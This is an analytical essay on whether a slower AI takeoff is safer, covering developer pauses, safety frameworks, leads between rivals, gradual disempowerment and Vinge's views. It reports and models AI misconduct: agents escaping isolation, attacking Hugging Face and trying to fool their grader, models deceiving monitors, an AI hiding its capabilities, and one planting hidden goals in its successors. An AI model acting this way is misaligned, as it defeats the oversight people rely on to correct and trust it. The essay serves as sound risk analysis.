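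This is good evidence that competition can weaken a commitment, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic has skipped any checks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but didn't lower any existing safeguards. The policy also says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it introduced regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's reasoning could also be correct, because whether a lone pause makes the world safer depends on whether rivals would slow down or take the lead.

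In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Critics still singled out the clause, according to Fortune (2025).

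The clause could start a decline in which each company justifies lowering its standards by citing another's. The conditions make that harder, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it was preparing a new version, so the clause may be changed or removed.

The Decoder's article on the framework also mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If competition was the reason, this would be the most direct evidence that a race makes developers skip safety checks. But the framework introduced automated tests, which take less time than tests by people, so the shorter reviews may be just as thorough.

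### A delay that OpenAI accepted

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down for safety after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its controls and paused the largest training run of its kind it had planned while it improved its safeguards. The pause affected development itself, where the race is fastest, but it came after something had already gone wrong.

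This pause is better evidence than the atmospheric check that a developer will slow down during a race, because it slowed OpenAI somewhat, while the check barely slowed the Manhattan Project. But a model that gets into outside systems is hard to ignore. A harder test would be whether a company sets aside a model that is extremely useful to its own researchers over a flaw that hasn't caused an incident. Once AI does most of the research, doing so would slow down everything else the company is developing.

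## The case that a slower takeoff is safer

A developer that slows down gives something up, and the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the extra time makes the outcome safer. Vinge believed that it would. Vinge (2005) saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one, which would look more like a natural disaster than a social change. One reason he gave was that a hard takeoff might be beyond any rational planning, while a soft one would leave room to plan and experiment. Later writers have added other reasons, and the case now rests on five claims about what happens when a takeoff lasts longer:

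- People have time to plan and experiment.
- Weaker systems show developers the faults of stronger ones in time to correct them.
- People outside the AI companies see the change coming and respond.
- Safety research and other defenses keep up with what AI can do.
- No single company or country gets far ahead of the rest.

Ord gives four reasons why fast self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, and three of them overlap with this list. It would probably speed up AI development more than it sped up safety work. It would make the jumps between models bigger, so society couldn't learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. It would also widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. His fourth reason is that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.

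These reasons are largely independent, so a slow takeoff could be safer for one of them even if the others are wrong.

### Time to plan and experiment

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the technology and politics of 1925–2025 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, the United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

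A fast takeoff would do more than make the same events happen sooner, because people can't think, talk or learn ten times faster and parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to a century in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

One objection is that AI would help people think. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers might help a lot, though someone would still have to read the advice, trust it and persuade others. A more serious objection is that extra time is useless to people who don't know what to plan for. Karnofsky (2024) warns in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI's risks could easily take decades to mature. If so, even a 20-year takeoff might end before the research was finished.

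Karnofsky argues that companies should adopt rough safety rules early, notice what goes wrong and revise them, much as they improve their products. On this view, critics should pay less attention to how rigorous the first version is and more to how often a company revises it.

A company that revises its rules every six months would make no revisions during a two-week takeoff, four during a two-year takeoff and forty during a twenty-year takeoff. The first few revisions probably fix the worst mistakes, so slowing a takeoff from weeks to years may matter more than slowing it from years to decades.

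### Learning from weaker systems

Amodei has changed his mind about the value of slowing down. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), he wasn't convinced in 2023 because models were then too limited for serious study of deception or loss of control. Today's models can show those problems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

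His main example comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. La Tercera reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorized way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and looked for ways to fool the system that graded them. Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances but helped the group. Few people would have predicted that last behavior by reasoning alone, and OpenAI saw it while the agents were still weak enough to stop.

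But these lessons may not apply to later systems with new abilities. For example, tests that catch deception by weaker models may miss it in more capable ones. A researcher quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how this could happen even when progress is steady. In its example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it thinks it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less capable for a year, so developers would spend that year studying faked behavior.

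Supporters of a slower takeoff reply that an AI has to learn to deceive before it can do it well, and its early attempts should be easier to catch. In November 2026, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relayed an Axios report that the companies' most advanced internal systems had given deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Staff evidently noticed some of these, but nobody can count the ones they missed, so the report is reassuring only about the less skilled attempts.

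Lessons from one model are also more likely to apply to the next if the next is only slightly better, but a long takeoff doesn't guarantee such small steps. Suppose two takeoffs each last four years and raise some measure of capability 65,536-fold. In one, a company builds 16 models, each twice as capable as the last, so it can study 15 intermediate systems along the way. In the other, it builds two models, each 256 times as capable as the last, and can study only one intermediate system, which leaves it far fewer chances to correct a mistake.

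### Warning for people outside the companies

If AI progresses gradually, it should become obvious that something enormous is happening before the danger is extreme, so governments can get involved. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* suggests that in a sudden takeoff, the conventional wisdom would still be that transformative AI was 30 years away.

That warning depends on people being able to see what AI can do. The Axios report of 24 November, which drew on more than two dozen sources, said employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models. Keeping a dangerous model inside a company protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it also hides how far AI has come. A takeoff that staff saw happen gradually could then seem sudden to everyone else.

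Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies tell them about slowing down. Anthropic says it has delayed a training run, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The same blog quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. During those months, AI could do more than the best public models showed.

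Secrets do leak, though, and the Axios report is an example. IBTimes UK describes several Democratic politicians reacting to it, including a senator who said delaying action until the following year was "absolutely indefensible." But a leak may not be enough to produce a sensible law.

Outside inspectors would be more reliable. Amodei has proposed that companies give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, to check safety practices and report incidents. METR's study of Anthropic took 85 days from start to publication, almost seven times the length of a 300-hour takeoff. A year-long takeoff would leave time for four such studies in a row, although permanent evaluators could presumably work faster than a team starting from nothing.

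People who see the change coming may still respond badly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that rapid progress could push governments into hasty measures, such as restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. It adds that rapid progress could also draw attention to the problem and lead to reform. A longer takeoff helps mainly by giving governments time to repeal a bad first law and try again.

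### Whether safety research keeps up

Amodei says that safety work is falling further behind, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Slowing the development of capabilities would give safety work time to catch up.

One objection is that safety depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capabilities, not on how long the takeoff lasts. If AI made both ten times faster, each new model would arrive with as much safety research behind it as before. If AI sped up safety research more than capabilities, a faster takeoff might even be safer.

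Chan and colleagues give an example of how that might happen. AI that is good at forecasting could predict when and how someone will attempt an attack with a biological or nuclear weapon. If forecasting is easier to automate than the skills needed to make such weapons, automation would leave people better defended at each level of danger. AI systems that do research also leave extensive logs, which a company can monitor continuously in a way that human staff would not accept.

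But Chan and colleagues also give reasons to expect safety to lag. Safety is hard to measure, especially if an AI hides its misbehavior, and AI improves fastest on tasks a machine can score. Automated researchers produce more experiments and code than people can review. If companies employ fewer human researchers, fewer people can review this work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

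The philosopher Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage won't be catastrophic, even if AI does most or all of the safety work. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. How much time AI would need depends on how much of the work can be sped up.

### A year's experiments in a month

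Suppose a company has to run 24 safety experiments on each new model before it can trust the model to help build the next one. Each experiment takes half a month, so one team running them one after another needs exactly a year. Now suppose that the time between models shrinks:

| Time between models | Experiments one team finishes | Teams needed for all 24, if they can run at once |
|---|---|---|
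| 12 months | 24 | 1 |
| 6 months | 12 | 2 |
| 3 months | 6 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 12 |

If four successive models follow this schedule, the sequence takes 22 months and the team finishes 44 of the 96 experiments it needs. The shortfall is worst for the most capable model, which gets two experiments. At one model a year, the sequence takes four years and the team finishes all 96.

The company could hire more teams to run experiments at the same time, but researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. To fit all 24 into a month one after another, AI would have to cut each one from 15 days to 30 hours.

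Part of an experiment may be impossible to shorten. Suppose researchers spend three of the 15 days watching the model carry out a long task, or waiting for managers to decide what a worrying result means. Even if AI did everything else instantly, 24 experiments in a row would take 72 days. If the company could split them into four independent series of six and run these at the same time, they would take 18 days, which fits into the month.

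So the shortest safe interval between models is the number of experiments in the longest dependent series, multiplied by the minimum time each one takes. This partly answers the objection about relative speed. Safety research keeps pace with capabilities only while this interval is shorter than the time it takes to build the next model. Training a leading model now takes about three months, so a 72-day interval would be short enough, but it won't be once companies learn to train much faster.

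The example leaves out two effects: a more capable model probably needs more experiments than its predecessor, but some results should carry over from one model to the next, which would reduce the number needed.

It also gives a way to judge the waiting periods that companies now discuss. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities, though it can use the model for safety research in the meantime. Four of the three-day experiments would fit in that time, one after another. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, enough for 20 to 30. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

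### What a year of delay has to achieve

Even a slowdown that works perfectly postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today. About 0.75% of them die each year, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. He concluded that the best delay is usually short, a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This holds even if the risk starts at 99%, because the best delay depends on how quickly the risk falls.

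Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations, and so weighs the benefit of delay against the risk from other threats to civilization in the meantime, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If that risk is about 0.1% a year, a year of delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, the reduction needed would be somewhat under one point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years of delay, though perhaps not for decades.

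Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves with every two years of delay. The first year then cuts it by almost six percentage points, but the seventh cuts it by only 0.7. Further delay stops being worthwhile after about six years by Bostrom's way of counting and after about twelve by Carlsmith's. If the risk halves only every ten years, those limits become about 10 and 38 years.

Most of these delays are shorter than the soft takeoff Vinge hoped for. Unless safety research is slow but keeps making progress, the argument supports a takeoff that lasts several years better than one that lasts several decades.

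### An AI that tampers with its successors

Ord's worry that one AI could corrupt all later ones applies even if nobody rushes the takeoff. The only requirement is an AI that builds other AIs and has goals its developers didn't intend. It could give its successors the same goals and teach them to hide them.

A slower takeoff gives investigators more time to discover the tampering. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering it in any month, and the AI builds twelve generations of successors. The chance of discovery before the end is 46% if each generation takes a month and above 99% if each takes a year.

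Each generation would probably hide the tampering better than the last. If the monthly chance of discovery halves with every generation, the totals fall to 10% and 70%. Time still helps a lot, but most of the benefit comes from the first two or three generations, when the AI is bad at hiding. This is a reason to go slowly at the beginning of a takeoff, before there is much evidence that anything is wrong. Extra time doesn't help if the first corrupted system is already too good to catch.

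### Whether anyone gets far ahead

A long takeoff gives rivals time to copy a leader, which should make it harder for any one to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate all the others. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* disputes how much protection this gives. For much of history, a 30-year technological lead probably wasn't enough for domination, but since the Industrial Revolution it probably has been. The review suggests that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, and that in a soft takeoff (closer to Christiano's sense than Vinge's), with progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough.

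The same rule favors a slower takeoff, because the leader needs a longer lead when progress is slower. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. By this rule, a seven-month lead becomes decisive when progress is about 50 times faster than the pace that required a 30-year lead, and a three-month lead when it is about 120 times faster. The rule is only a conjecture, and a lead in AI models may not translate into a lead in weapons or industry. An actor with a decisive advantage might also be too cautious or too ethical to use it.

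### One careful project

If spreading power widely means that many careless developers build powerful AI, a fast takeoff by one careful project might be safer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that political and economic competition mostly determines the outcome of a slow takeoff, with no "real locus of control". In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI controls the whole process and can do everything right without having to persuade a government.

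Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If five careless projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 41%. A single project could therefore take four times the risk of any one of them and still be the safer choice. But if the projects all use similar methods and would fail for the same reason, the combined chance could be close to 10%, and having only one project would offer almost no advantage. If the takeoff were slow enough, the other four projects could also learn from a minor accident at one of them.

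The case for the single project also depends on other assumptions. The careful developer must be in the lead, although close races tend to reward developers who take more risks. It must make its AI safe with little trial and error, so its theory must be right before it starts. The people in charge must also be trustworthy, since MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion.

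These conditions could all hold without a fast takeoff. Carlsmith describes a leader "burning a lead", which means using its head start to slow down and work on safety. The leader can do this only for as long as its lead lasts, so a project a few months ahead might have very little time. But a careful project with a year's lead would have good reason to use it. This scenario is attractive because one careful developer is far enough ahead to choose its own pace, and it would probably choose a slower one.

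## The dangers of a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff has its own dangers, even if a careful developer with a long lead chooses it. One country or company may still come to dominate the rest. People may lose influence without anyone seizing power, and may get used to each change before they object to it. Dangerous systems would also be available for longer and to more people.

### Leads counted in years and in ideas

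Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could come to dominate the world even in a takeoff lasting several years, because the lead it would need shrinks as progress speeds up. Many people find a gradual takeoff reassuring because they doubt that any project could get so far ahead. Leads of a few months or years are fairly common, and a company might maintain one by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo thought no one came to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies had decades to steal ideas and could steal them from a whole economy.

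In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a leader would have a good chance of keeping its lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. Suppose every project finds one new idea a month and the leader is 36 ideas ahead, which is a lead of three years. If everyone then starts finding ten ideas a month, the same 36 ideas are a lead of less than four months.

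He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This holds only if each car relies on its own engine, as a project would if it used only its own discoveries. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance hardly grows and the lead in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for public research, which helps the follower as much as the leader.

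The size of this effect follows from his assumption that a project finds ideas in proportion to the number it can already use. Public ideas reach both projects, so they don't change the gap. If the leader finds a share *s* of its new ideas itself, the gap grows by a factor of 10<sup>s</sup> while the pace rises tenfold. For a leader that starts 36 ideas ahead, this gives:

| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Gap after a tenfold speed-up | Lead at the new pace |
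|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 ideas | 36 months |
| 50% | 114 ideas | 11 months |
| 30% | 72 ideas | 7 months |
| 10% | 45 ideas | 4.5 months |

If domination takes a 30-year lead at the old pace, the leader needs to be 360 ideas ahead, and only a project that finds every idea itself gets that far. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In this model, such a company would fall well short of 360 ideas unless it began with a much longer lead or the pace rose far more than tenfold.

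Kokotajlo told a commenter that the correction led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, because a takeoff spread across many projects works against domination. He still thought domination was probably more likely than in the past, since leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as AI research.

### Companies and countries

Christiano had objected to the 2019 argument for a different reason. A company needs chips, energy and data from the rest of the economy, and it pays for them by selling things. If it hoards its technology, it has less money to spend on research than rivals that sell theirs. To own more compute than everyone else combined, it would have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano thought that would make it a coalition of states rather than a project.

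He accepted the argument for nations. As the *Review* quotes him, "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up. A government can also tax a growing economy to pay for a secret project, so it doesn't have to sell what the project invents.

Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably already taken over by its own AI, gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than war. If that is possible, Christiano's distinction is reassuring only where governments can control their largest companies.

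A country might not need a war to dominate the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots do the work, so output buys more labor, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Suppose a bloc of countries starts with 60% of world output, and the bloc and the rest of the world neither trade nor copy each other. The bloc's share rises to 67% by the time its output has doubled, 86% when its output has grown tenfold, and 98% after a hundredfold increase. If both sides had grown at the same constant percentage, the share would have stayed at 60%.

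Copying is the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. An American company with the best AI could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build new machines in German factories, but the machines would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only by making a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, to extend their controls on AI chips. Forethought considers it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

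A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied in a comment that ideas leak at a human pace. If it takes a year to steal a design and learn to use it, a follower is a year behind. When the leader is moving 100 times as fast as usual, that year equals a century of ordinary progress. But the follower would have AI too, and AI might be very good at working out how a stolen design works. Whether a long takeoff protects against domination therefore depends partly on whether AI speeds up copying as much as invention.

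*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma's report for the research organization RAND, also finds that domination doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Sytsma modeled a leader and a follower competing in AI capabilities, AI deployment across the economy and computing infrastructure, and found three ways for a temporary lead to become decisive, only one of which was an intelligence explosion.

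Even a long balance of power might eventually end. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts that a slow takeoff would produce many systems of similar ability, which might keep each other in check for a while. But a ruler whose servants are computers can reprogram them to want to obey, so it has little reason to fear revolt, and once power is concentrated it may stay concentrated. A monopoly doesn't have to lead to conquest, though. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and didn't bomb the Soviet Union.

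These arguments weaken one reason for preferring a slow takeoff, but they give little reason to prefer a fast one, in which a leader has to keep its lead for only a few weeks. Kokotajlo still wants to delay superintelligence. He and several others wrote "AI 2040", a policy roadmap for doing so, and Lawfare interviewed him about it on a podcast.

### Losing influence by not being needed

A slow takeoff could go badly even if nobody gets far ahead and every AI does what its owner asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they can't run without human participation. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being needed. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

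Firms pay people because they need workers, and people spend their pay on what they want. In the United States, labor had received about 60% of national output for over a century, according to the 2025 paper, and consumers accounted for about 70% of spending. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what firms produce.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing its army. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used AI for its police and army, would need its citizens even less.

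Cultures need people to spread their ideas. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out when their community failed, which limited its harm. AI systems could write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other, so a harmful ideology could survive without many human followers.

People might lose influence during a slow takeoff even as they get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. If the state taxes all income at the same rate, workers supply 60% of its revenue. AI then raises output to 400, and the workers' share falls to 20%. They now earn 80, a third more than before, but supply only a fifth of the state's revenue, and a general strike would stop much less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people also struggle to afford food, energy or land because AI-run businesses outbid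 them.

### How each loss leads to the next

Voters could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, win rules that favor further replacement, and earn even more. Competition also encourages replacement, because a firm or army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

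A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer relies on their work. If the government regulates AI-written propaganda, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving citizens more power over the state would leave it more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

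In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in this account runs in only one direction, with each loss of influence making the next more likely and society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely, because people form movements, change laws and fight over new technology, so a trend can reverse or split into several. He also thinks people may react to superhuman AI before it exists, and he calls a break in society caused by its expected arrival a "social singularity".

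His objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but a major social conflict wouldn't necessarily be a safe way to stop it. Opposition might also fail if it came after people had lost much of their bargaining power. Its timing probably matters more than whether people object at all, because a strike by workers who produce 60% of output is a much stronger threat than one by workers who produce 20%.

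A longer takeoff has mixed effects on this danger. If AI replaces workers over 40 years, a country that votes every four years has ten elections in which to respond, but if it happens over four years, the country has only one. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that fast cultural change leaves people no time to learn which new influences are harmful. But firms and governments couldn't hand over most of their work to AI during a two-week takeoff, so the danger arises mainly in takeoffs that last years or decades. It would remain even if developers could make each AI obedient.

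### Getting used to each step

People may also fail to object because no single change seems large enough. Jedlička describes a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh that uses the image of a frog in slowly heating water. In her scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights accumulate and weaken society until it collapses.

Whether a slow takeoff avoids public protest depends on whether people compare the present with the recent past or with a fixed limit. Suppose AI's share of important decisions rises from 5% to 95%, and the public protests only if the share rises by at least 20 percentage points in a year. A one-year takeoff raises it by 90 points and sets off protest, but a steady ten-year takeoff raises it by nine points a year and never does. If people instead protest once the share passes half, they do so in both cases, and in the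 slower one they have about five years left to act.

Prosperity could also hide the danger. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers in that model would have little reason to complain until late in the process.

Jedlička replies that people respond to what they believe is happening. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a belief that AI will soon take over could cause a sudden reaction even if AI had improved only gradually. On a smaller scale, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk noted in 2015 that a wave of public discussion had followed Bostrom's book "far sooner than I imagined", though AI itself had not suddenly become dangerous. Local opposition to data centers also suggests that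 people can object to a gradual build-up.

The economics writer Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that in three years AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, yet people don't count this as an intelligence explosion. If people get used to progress that quickly, superhuman AI might not shock them either. Smith doubts that steady progress is any safer than an explosion, since at the current rate AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

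But Smith expects the economic effects to be uneven. Firms tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough, which produces what he calls "little local Singularities". Workers in a profession that lost most of its jobs in a year would notice, even if AI as a whole had improved smoothly. Habituation is therefore a bigger problem for changes that affect everyone a little, such as growing surveillance, than for those that hit one group hard.

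### More years of danger

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains Bostrom's distinction between the two. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation and grows with time, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The risk that a new superintelligence turns against people is a step risk. A slow takeoff adds a state risk, because the world spends years with AI that can help people do great harm but can't yet protect everyone from it.

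Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the risk of delaying superintelligence to the risk facing a patient with heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The risk of dying on any one day without the operation is small, but it adds up. He worries that AI systems just short of human level could spread the ability to make biological weapons, fill the sky with autonomous drones, disrupt politics or provoke a major war. He also thinks a pause could prolong the danger from existing systems, which better AI might have helped reduce.

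A slow takeoff also gives more groups time to reach each level of ability. A group one year behind the leader would get its first human-level system just as a one-year takeoff ended, whereas in a ten-year takeoff it would have such systems for the last nine years. Governments would also have more time to suspect and sabotage each other.

Suppose the chance that superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe is 20% after a one-year takeoff but only 5% after a ten-year one, because developers had more time to make it safe. Suppose each year of takeoff also carries a fixed risk of a catastrophe from misuse or war. These figures are invented, but they show when the longer takeoff is worse:

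| Yearly risk from misuse or war | Total risk, one-year takeoff | Total risk, ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20.4% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 21.6% | 22.4% |
| 3% | 22.4% | 29.9% |

The shorter and longer takeoffs are equally dangerous when the yearly risk is about 1.9%. If ten years of work reduced the risk from superintelligence only to 15%, the longer takeoff would be more dangerous at any yearly risk above about 0.7%.

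The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay fixed, since more groups would have dangerous systems over time. Suppose instead that two groups have them at the start, the number of groups doubles every two years, and each group adds 0.2% to the yearly risk. As before, the risk from superintelligence halves every four and a half years, falling from 20% to 5% over the nine extra years.

| Length of takeoff | Risk from misuse or war | Risk from superintelligence | Total risk |
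|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4% | 20% | 20.3% |
| 3 years | 1.6% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| 6 years | 5.5% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| 10 years | 22.0% | 5% | 25.9% |

The safest takeoff here lasts about six years. In the seventh year, 16 groups would add 3.2% to the risk, while another year of safety work would cut the risk from superintelligence by only 1.3 percentage points.

Estimates of the background danger are much lower than the level that would favor a fast takeoff. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's figures for catastrophes that would end or permanently cripple civilization. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics together add up to about 0.003% a year. Engineered pandemics add about 0.03%, and the total is still more than 50 times lower than the break-even figure of 1.9%. Its rough guess is that a year's delay would cut the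 risk from AI by about one percentage point, so waiting is clearly worthwhile on those numbers.

However, Ord's figures are averages over a century, and the years of a takeoff might be far more dangerous than average. They also leave out disasters that kill millions without threatening civilization, which a long takeoff would make more likely. The exposure argument therefore depends on how much AI raises the yearly risk, which nobody has measured.

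More groups could also mean more attempts to build superintelligence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that actors who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the overall risk. If a technique halved the danger, a group that would otherwise have waited could decide to go ahead.

Governments can reduce the yearly risk without shortening the takeoff, for example by screening orders for dangerous biological materials or restricting access to the most capable systems. In the second table, a ten-year takeoff in which the number of groups stayed at two would have a total risk of about 9%, the lowest figure there. A fast takeoff ends the exposure only if the resulting superintelligence is safe and can protect people from misuse and war. If a one-year takeoff ended with several hostile governments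 each controlling a superintelligence, the yearly risk would continue and could increase.

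## Whether the pace can be chosen

A six-year takeoff may be safer than a one-year takeoff, but that helps only if people can choose the pace, and Vinge doubted that they could.

### Someone else will get it first

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In 2007 he told Reason that governments would find it very hard to block the Singularity, except by blowing up the world. He thought it somewhat more plausible that they would pervert it.

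The argument needs four premises:

- Each advance is so valuable that somebody will pursue it despite the danger.
- More than one group can make it.
- A group that holds back doesn't slow the others.
- The groups can't make an agreement that binds them all.

The first seems safe for AI. How much the second and third matter depends on how far behind the other groups are. Suppose the leading developer stops for six months while the next one, two months behind, carries on. The advance then arrives two months late instead of six. In general, the delay is the length of the stop or the gap to the nearest developer who didn't stop, whichever is shorter.

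Vinge's argument is therefore strong against one company stopping alone but weaker against a group stopping together. Recent estimates of China's lag suggest that if every American company stopped, the advance would come up to six or seven months late. The delay could reach 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies depend on following American ones as much as ChinaTalk says. A ban could therefore postpone the Singularity even if Vinge is right that it can't prevent it.

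The fourth premise has exceptions. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to limit their experiments with recombinant DNA, and treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither case closely matches AI, since the biologists expected to resume before long, and owning a bomb doesn't speed up research on the next one. Still, competitors sometimes make agreements about dangerous technology and keep them.

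### Making people smarter

Vinge thought bans were futile, so he looked for other ways to get a soft takeoff. In September 2005 he recommended intelligence amplification (IA), using technology to make people more capable instead of building machines that think on their own. He had argued in 1993 that this was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He counted everyday tools as IA, and thought that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, software to help groups make decisions, and direct links between brains and computers.

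IA had practical advantages too. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of whom never thought about the Singularity. The Internet could also let a great many thoughtful people follow a takeoff and offer advice.

Vinge reported an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, and that a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive than a person with superhuman powers. Vinge had worried about the same thing in 1993, when he wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He accepted the objection. To reduce the danger, he suggested that governments and universities encourage public research, since nobody can ban secret military work, and that as many people as possible benefit from the results. He considered humanity as a whole already a greater-than-human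 source of wisdom.

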